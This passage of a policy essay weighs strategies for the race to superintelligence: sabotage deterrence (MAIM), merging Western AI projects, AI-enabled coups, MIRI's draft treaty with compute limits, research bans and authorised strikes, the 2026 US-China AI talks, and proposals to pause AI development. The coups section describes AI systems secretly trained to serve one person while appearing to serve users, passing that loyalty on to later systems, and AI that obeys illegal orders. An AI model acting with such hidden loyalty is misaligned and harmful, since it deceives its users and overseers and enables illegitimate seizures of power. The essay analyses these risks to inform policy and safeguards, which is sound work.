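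That last objection is the most serious. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters because it would destroy things the attacker already has, whereas sabotage mostly denies a state something it does not yet have. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, trying to build it costs 5, and giving up is worth nothing. The attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of succeeding. Threatening the state's other assets would lower that threshold, but it would also make war more likely.

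Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. Repeated interference would slow the project, force the state to spend money on protection and show everyone how far it was prepared to go. They say critics make too much of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM would disable a project pre-emptively, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme.

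This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a rival, but it gives up much of the claim to stability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the computer worm Stuxnet as an example of covert sabotage. After it was discovered in 2010, Iran went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its enrichment sites. China and Russia, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which they could respond to such an attack.

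Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many of the dangers RAND describes come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. Still, announcing the threat of sabotage and building better tools for it could make leaders quicker to use those tools.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned the premise that one state could get decisively ahead. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, sets out their criticisms. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise this one as the point that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Defenders of the premise answer that a few months could become an overwhelming lead once AI systems do the research themselves. Both sides are extrapolating, because nobody has yet observed AI systems fully running the research that improves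 them. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, states have less reason to race or to sabotage their rivals.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that states have less to fear from a rival that reaches AGI first. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience is the better policy if a country can survive coming second, because nobody has to attack on the basis of a guess. Resilience would fail if the first superintelligence could overwhelm any defence.

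### One project or several

Amodei wants close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, which leaves open whether the companies should merge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily find the site, and that China would not wait to see whether the project ended in American domination or in an accident that killed everyone. They add that staffing would be difficult, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance.

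Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to reach a similar conclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises their paper as arguing that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers merging the West's projects into one. A merger would end the race between Western companies, and it might lengthen their lead over China and give them more time for safety work. But it might also frighten China into racing harder. A single project could be easier to guard, but it could also attract more determined thieves. Hadshar and Davidson thought the overall effects on racing and security could be good or bad. They were more confident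 that a merger would concentrate power, since no other Western developer would have comparable AI to check the project, and they leaned against it mainly for that reason.

How much a merger helps depends on whether projects fail independently. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and the leaders of a single project have a 20% chance of seizing power, but competition between five projects reduces that chance to 3%. If failures are independent, the total risk is 28% with one project and 43% with five. If the five projects use such similar methods that they would all lose control or all keep it, the total risk with five is 13%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger of each project can still disagree about a merger.

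### How a small group could take control

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined the concentration of power more closely in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country has so far needed many people to help, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do their jobs has much less need to persuade them. The report describes three ways this could happen:

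- *Open loyalty.* A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person and not the law. If the systems control weapons, there may be nobody left to refuse an illegal order.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If that system helps to build later ones, it could give them the same loyalty, and governments and armies might adopt them without knowing.
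- *Exclusive access.* A few people use the most capable AI before anyone else can, to plan strategy, design weapons, hack computers or influence opinion.

The recommended safeguards are AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and rules that give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. No coup has yet happened in this way, so the argument is an inference from the fact that earlier plotters needed other people. It is strongest where AI could directly replace those who carry out orders. Amodei similarly worries that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and he suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch.

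Anthropic uses much the same reasoning to argue that China's Communist Party should not lead in AI. The need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian governments, and AI may remove that limit, but it could do so in a democracy too. The entente assumes its members will stay democratic, yet the AI that gave them their lead would make it easier for someone inside one of them to take over. By then, the coalition would also have weakened the outside powers that might have opposed the new regime.

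### OpenAI's founders and its charter

The people who have tried to build AGI did not trust one another to control it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would build AGI first. In 2017 they were negotiating a new for-profit structure in which Musk wanted control. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed Musk and Altman about it that September, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

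They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear, so they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why he wanted so badly to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

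Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own positions when they wrote the email, so it is not neutral evidence. But these four people had chosen to work together, knew one another well and agreed about the danger. If they could not trust each other's assurances, a foreign government that has only read a company's mission statement has much less reason to trust that company's. Later events support this. Musk and Sutskever each left and started a competing company, and Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. OpenAI began as a safeguard against one company's control of AGI, but it helped to produce several more competitors.

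OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the opposite policy. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The company would settle the details case by case, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI thus accepts that someone else could build AGI well, whereas a pivotal act or the entente would stop rivals from trying.

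However, OpenAI decides for itself whether another project shares its values, and a company that wants to keep racing can always find fault with its competitors. OpenAI has continued to compete. If it kept the promise, two of the leading projects would merge, which would slow the race but create the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson feared. The charter would therefore work better if outsiders judged when the condition had been met and could supervise the combined project.

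### What governments have adopted

By December 2026, no government had publicly adopted the entente or MAIM as its doctrine, though the United States was already doing some of what Amodei recommends. He says its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment have contributed greatly to its lead over China, and he wants Congress to tighten them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington has come to believe that whoever reaches AGI first will win. Yet Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, were still offering six model strategies to help the country develop its own.

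The US government acted against the spirit of the entente the day after Amodei published his June essay. On 12 June, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. Lawfare reported in October that the models were available again on 1 July. The coalition's offer to potential members depends on the country with the best AI continuing to share it, and even a short suspension gives them a reason to doubt that it will.

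No state has announced which AI developments would lead it to sabotage a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the danger of sabotage exists anyway, and intelligence agencies may well have made plans. Agencies can carry out a secret plan, but it will not deter a rival that is unaware of it.

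## MIRI's draft treaty to halt work toward superintelligence

MIRI, where Yudkowsky developed the idea of a pivotal act, now wants governments to act together and in public to stop all work toward superintelligence. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project, by contrast, acts alone and usually in secret. MIRI's staff have drafted an international agreement detailed enough for readers to check who could make a mistake under it and who could correct one.

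### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI has changed course before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In 2020 Soares wrote that its main research effort of the previous three years had "largely failed".

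In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it was turning to policy and wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until recently, Bourgon wrote, its staff had put much more hope in using some form of aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, which is roughly what a pivotal act would do. They had since lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) gave the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere.

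Bourgon thought such policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but defended them because every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to work. One colleague disagreed in a footnote to the same update, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should make technical arguments to government scientists and laboratories.

The change of strategy weakens the third premise of Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act, that persuasion and regulation will not stop everyone. His colleagues still think persuasion and regulation will probably fail, but no longer think them clearly worse than the alternatives. MIRI has also reversed itself twice on matters this basic, so it should prefer plans that would let it change course again.

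### Limits on computing

In November 2025 four members of MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They present the draft as an example for governments to negotiate over, and call many of its numbers guesses. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead safely, which MIRI's announcement of the draft says could mean decades.

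The main limits apply to the computing used to train an AI, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Scher and colleagues use computing as a rough substitute for danger because nobody can reliably predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Members would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and all post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training.

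These limits are well below current practice. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

Members would also have 120 days to bring every large group of AI chips under monitoring. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI models on them.

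The limit on chips makes the limits on training easier to enforce. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in the standard format. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, or 5.5 × 10^20 per day.

| Training computing (FLOP) | Significance | Time needed on 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Inspectors must approve anything larger | 18 days |
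| 10^23 | Limit for post-training | 6 months |
| 10^24 | Limit for any training | 5 years |
| 10^25 | About 30 models had passed this by 2025 | 50 years |

Scher and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions. They calculate that, with a lower-precision number format and 50% utilization, the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

A hidden group of chips could be larger than 16. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Under the table's assumptions, 100 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. One such violation would probably not be dangerous with 2025 methods, since developers had already trained many models with that much compute, but it could become dangerous if methods improved.

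One reader instead objected that the limit was too strict. The reader calculated that 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, none of which had caused a catastrophe. A member of the team replied that the agreement was meant to stop training far short of that size.

The agreement would also control the supply of new chips. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. Besides ASML, the supply chain depends heavily on NVIDIA, which designs most AI chips, and on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

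The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training would not be enough once an existing AI could do a substantial part of AI research. Amodei said in June 2026 that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, which suggests that the world is closer to that point. An agreement signed now might also have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive.

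### The ban on research

Limits on computing become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP a little over two years from now would match a run of 10^25 today, and people could eventually train dangerous AI on home computers.

Article VIII therefore restricts research itself. It covers research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A division of the coalition's technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such research and track where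 they now work. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may have to be severe.

The treaty's drafters dislike their own proposal's restrictions on research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that the alternative is worse, because if methods kept improving, governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

The draft's restrictions on research are the part that comes closest to what Mill meant by silencing an opinion. Restricting research isn't quite the same, because a paper on cheaper training is more like a recipe than an opinion, and Mill allowed precautions against poison. Nothing in the draft stops anyone from saying that the danger is exaggerated or that their country should leave. Mill answered those who said that governments must act by arguing that this freedom to disagree is what entitles a government to act on a disputed belief.

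But some of the best arguments about AI are research results. Suppose someone thinks a new training method would produce AIs that are both more capable and much safer. They would have to describe the method and try it to show this, and the division could forbid both. The officials who enforce the halt would control the experiments most likely to show that it was unnecessary. Mill's argument from assurance applies here, since people can't be very confident in a belief that nobody is allowed to test.

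One critic argued that the ban would also slow alignment research, because researchers need capable AIs to study and to help with the work. The critic preferred to keep building more powerful models as long as people could control them. A defender expected that safety researchers who needed more computing could ask the governing body for it. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it judges safe, and some of these could exceed the 10^24 limit. It also leaves research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, unrestricted. Whether this would be enough for alignment research would depend on how readily officials granted exceptions.

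The draft treaty also depends on a boundary between AGI research and other research, which nobody has drawn. One reader summed up Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and bans it. A member of MIRI's team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

### Test results that stay secret

Article XIII lets the technical body test the models that members train under supervision, to judge whether the limits need to change. The body may give member governments a summary of the results. MIRI's *Summary* describes the details as "secret by default", but the body's director-general can release them to governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

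There are reasons to keep test results secret, since they can reveal a company's trade secrets or show others how to get dangerous abilities out of a model. But the rule for releasing results clearly covers tests that show unexpected danger and probably excludes tests that show a model to be harmless, which a critic of the limits would need. The two leading governments would see more, because the technical body must give them all the information it receives or produces. Everyone else would have to trust their interpretation. A panel of outside scientists with access to the results, including some who oppose the halt, would fix much of this at little risk.

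### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the coalition. Under Article III, the council acts only when both agree, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. Under Article XIV, the same two governments can amend the agreement by themselves. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them.

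The veto protects the agreement against one government's mistakes, but it can also block good changes. If each of the two governments judges a proposed change correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a harmful change would pass only 4% of the time, compared with 20% if one government decided alone. But a good change would pass only 64% of the time. The blocked changes could include relaxing a limit that had turned out to be needlessly strict, or tightening one because methods had improved. In an emergency the director-general can change some limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

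Each government could also use the rule to protect itself. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's approval, so China could block one in China and the United States could block one in Nevada. Both governments also seem to have to approve any finding that a member has broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues thus allow the kind of veto that Baruch ruled out in 1946, presumably because neither government would sign otherwise.

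That leaves mutual suspicion between the two. Each would keep spying on the other, and the agreement would forbid either to interfere with this. Both would promise to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Either could still use force if it caught the other cheating and the council was deadlocked.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a country or group when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence or is about to try. These actions include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and they are allowed even if the target has not signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues reason that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so stopping it is self-defence.

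The draft treaty limits such attacks. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, must keep harm to civilians as low as practical, and must stop once the danger is over. The attacker must publicly explain what it is doing and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council reviews every attack, but only afterwards, and either leading government could presumably block a finding against itself.

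Any member can act without prior permission, so the most alarmed one can decide for all, as under MAIM. Article II makes a mistake more likely because under it, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. If a country outside the agreement trained a translation system with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than China's DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024, members could treat this as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity.

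One of the precedents cited for Article XII shows the danger of acting on suspicion. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, partly to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction, after it obstructed weapons inspectors. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's obstruction had made the suspicion reasonable, but it was largely wrong.

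Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on the claim that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The threshold formula from the discussion of Mill limits how risky the agreement itself can be. If rivals left alone had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agreement had an even chance of preventing it, the agreement would reduce the total risk only if its own chance of causing an equal catastrophe was below about 5%. A strike on a nuclear power's data centres could well carry a higher risk than that, though the agreement as a whole might not if such strikes were very unlikely. At 10%, the case therefore depends heavily on nobody ever using Article XII against a nuclear power. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 50% could accept a much riskier agreement.

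### Leaving without the chips

The agreement has no end date, but Article XV lets a member leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often contain a similar clause, but this one is unusual in requiring the departing country, during those twelve months, to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Afterwards, other members may still use force if it tries to build a superintelligence.

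A country that decided the halt was a mistake could therefore leave the treaty, but it still could not resume the halted work. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this restriction. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and even one such case involving superintelligence might be too many. But the right to leave an agreement normally helps correct it, because the other members must keep it worth belonging to. Under this treaty, almost all of that pressure would come from the United States and China, because nobody could easily force them to give up their chips.

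A critic who had wargamed agreements of this type said that they often broke down. Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to keep members in the agreement, including switches that would let each leading government permanently shut off the other's chips, but they leave these out of the draft.

In other respects the halt would be fairly easy to undo. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would give more warning if a country broke away, but decided against it because the chips are so useful. If the two governments concluded that they had been wrong, the data centres would still be there, whereas a pivotal act that melted the chips would leave nothing to switch back on. The two governments would also have to invite all the members to a conference every three years to review the agreement. The conference could not change anything by itself, but it would give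 other countries a regular chance to object publicly.

### The standing of other countries

Much of the proposal fits Critch's idea of a pivotal process, because many institutions would do separate parts of the work and each country would find the chips on its own territory. Scher and colleagues also describe a path in six stages. It starts with joint declarations and communication channels, moves to binding limits only after both sides have tested ways to check them, and ends with the safe creation of a superintelligence. People could stop or change course between stages, which is the main advantage Critch claims for gradual change.

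The finished agreement fits his idea less well. Two governments would make all the important decisions, and member countries could attack countries that refused to join. The coalition would be close to a singleton within its field, like the authority that Baruch proposed for atomic energy.

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Their governments could raise disputes and get an answer within five days, request inspections, and send a representative to the division that classifies research, but they would have no vote. Taiwan's factories make most of the chips the agreement covers, but its disputed status might prevent it from being a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound anyway.

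They defend the small council because it reflects existing power and because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must approve each change. The council could admit more members later. A small council is realistic, since one made up of 190 governments with vetoes could hardly decide anything. But requiring a majority of all the agreement's members to approve certain decisions, such as an attack on a country outside the agreement, would at least give those not on the council some say.

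Citizens would depend on their own governments. In a democracy they could vote for a party that promised to leave or renegotiate, and a legislature would normally have to pass the laws that enforce the agreement. Chinese citizens could not do this. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian rulers, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and nobody would have consented to that either. This is their strongest answer on consent. It justifies stopping the company, but it doesn't justify denying the other 190 or so governments a vote on how to do it.

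### The comparison with wartime alliances

China and the United States distrust each other, but MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that they would put their rivalry aside and sign the agreement if their leaders came to see superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis. It compares the agreement to past alliances between enemies who faced something worse. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

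The essay also argues that deterrence cannot deal with the threat, although Scher and colleagues, in their notes on Article XII, call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". According to the essay, some people will want to build a superintelligence whatever the risk, because they believe it would bring them unlimited wealth and power. Deterrence won't stop all of them, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to succeed. That could be expensive, but at the peak of the Second World War the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war.

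These examples show that governments that hate each other can still cooperate. They are weaker evidence that this coalition would form, because the Persian and Japanese armies had already invaded and nobody had to be persuaded that the threat existed. The essay concedes that people could reasonably object that the threat from AI is not clear, external or possible to defeat, but predicts that it will become clearer with time.

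Duration is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues are asking two rivals to cooperate for decades. By the essay's own dates, most of the alliances it lists lasted two to six years and none lasted longer than ten. The longest, between the Chinese parties, was followed by a return to civil war. These alliances could be short because the enemy eventually lost. A superintelligence that nobody has built can't be defeated, and the danger would remain for as long as people knew how to make the chips.

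The coalition would not need to include every country. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years. In a later post, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could stop the remaining countries even if they did not sign. A reader replying to *The Coalition* hoped for an easier arrangement, in which the United States and China kept AGI from everyone further behind, much as Washington and Moscow had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. That would be less risky than a confrontation between the two countries, but the two leading programmes, which MIRI fears most, would keep running.

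### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, but neither came close to proposing a halt. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Two days later the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", but this is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious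 enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

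Some of this matches the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe. Their first stage includes a joint declaration by the two heads of state ruling out certain uses of AI, and their second includes secure channels between senior officials. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they expected progress to begin with modest steps like these.

The two governments have not announced any of the other early steps, such as telling each other where their large data centres are, giving notice of major training runs or working together on ways to inspect chips. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, whereas the draft would normally allow sales between members. Neither government has said anything like the draft's preamble, in which both would declare themselves alarmed that a superintelligence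 would kill everyone. Bessent stressed that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The understanding restricts what armies may let an AI decide, but it doesn't limit how capable an AI anyone may build. Either government could have agreed to everything announced so far while still intending to build a superintelligence first.

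## Whether a halt without an end date assumes too much

MIRI's draft treaty would last until AI development could safely go ahead, and it names the governments that could change it. Most public calls for a halt are a page or two long. Many more people have signed them than will read a draft treaty, and the calls differ a good deal on how the halt would end.

### Fixed terms, open terms and conditions

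The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "for at least 6 months". The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could go on, as could the use of products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

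The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but a laboratory could have stopped for six months and started again without asking anyone. Supporters only had to think that six months of preparation was worth six months of lost progress. No leading laboratory stopped. The six months ended that September, and the institute marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

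Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought six months was far too short. A week after the letter, he called in TIME for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as methods improved. He argued that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined, and even at some risk of a nuclear response.

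He gave no condition for lifting the moratorium. He wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, and that learning how might well take 30 years or more, so he presumably did not mean the moratorium to last forever. He and Soares renewed the proposal in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander understood them to expect a ban lasting decades. But a reader of the article alone could not tell which discovery would be enough to end the moratorium, or who would announce it.

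Yudkowsky was at least open that his treaty would rest on force. In notes added over the next two days, he wrote that every law and treaty does, and that he had been frank about this partly to help honest critics argue that his treaty wasn't worth it. He also denied some readers' accusation that he had proposed a nuclear first strike.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has a condition in place of a date. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in force until two things exist:

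1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Hundreds of public figures, including several pioneers of AI, signed the petition at the start, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. The total has since reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy run by the campaign group Ekō.

### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *S. 4214* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The bill was meant to slow AI development and give democracy time to catch up, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Unusually, it makes clear who decides when the halt ends. But if Congress could not agree on a law, the moratorium would continue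 by default.

In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

In September Sanders went further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. The two lawmakers' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a separate pause on advanced AI, which would end once a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence has no condition for lifting it. People who broke either could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could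 face a "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly enough to include any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is AGI by the usual definitions. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released a model that its president thought might already qualify as AGI. The bill also bans AI systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models can do that. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but an official could use these definitions to stop much ordinary work.

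Even some supporters may not want the ban to be permanent. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it as calling a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". A "permanent" ban would be less lasting in a statute than in a treaty, because a later Congress could repeal the statute. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

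| Proposal | What it would stop | When the halt would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Each laboratory |
| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | Large training runs everywhere | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
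| Data centre bill, March 2026 | New data centres in the United States | When Congress passes safeguards | Congress |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence | In 2040 | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repeals the law | Congress |

### Who would judge that the condition is met

Because of the Statement's condition, its signatories assume less than someone who supports an outright ban. They do not claim to know that superintelligence can never be safe, and they leave it to others to decide when the signatories have been proved wrong.

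But the Statement does not specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or what evidence they should want. A requirement of broad consensus gives any sizeable minority a veto. *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in, while Alexander puts the danger below 25%. Researchers who disagree this much about the danger may also disagree about whether it has passed.

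The second condition raises the same difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the Future of Life Institute supported the Statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% agreed with it and only 5% backed the status quo. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two points, so chance does not explain the gap.

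The wording matters more, because the 64% includes people who want no superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe and controllable and people who want none ever, and only the first group agrees with the Statement. The 5% preferred fast, unregulated development, which is an easy position to reject. Nobody asked respondents how long they would wait, whether they would accept later cures for diseases in return, or whether they would risk a war to enforce the ban. The survey is good evidence that Americans dislike the way companies are now pursuing superhuman AI, but weak evidence of support for an indefinite worldwide halt, and it doesn't cover the other 96% of the world's people.

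Public support might also stay low after the danger had passed. Alexander points out that people dislike AI for many reasons, including lost jobs, bad art and cheating students. If those complaints persisted, the second condition might never be met, and a ban meant to prevent extinction would continue because people worried about their jobs. A democracy is entitled to make that choice, but most of those who signed to prevent extinction did not intend it.

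### What delay costs people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If a superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean that about 7.3% of people die who would otherwise have lived. To save as many people now alive in expectation, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points.

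The required reduction depends on the starting risk, because people whom an early launch would have killed lose nothing by a delay. If launching now carries a 20% risk, a ten-year delay must lower it to about 14% to be worthwhile. If the risk is 90%, lowering it to 89% is enough. If the risk is below 7%, no ten-year delay is worthwhile by this measure, even one that removes the danger completely.

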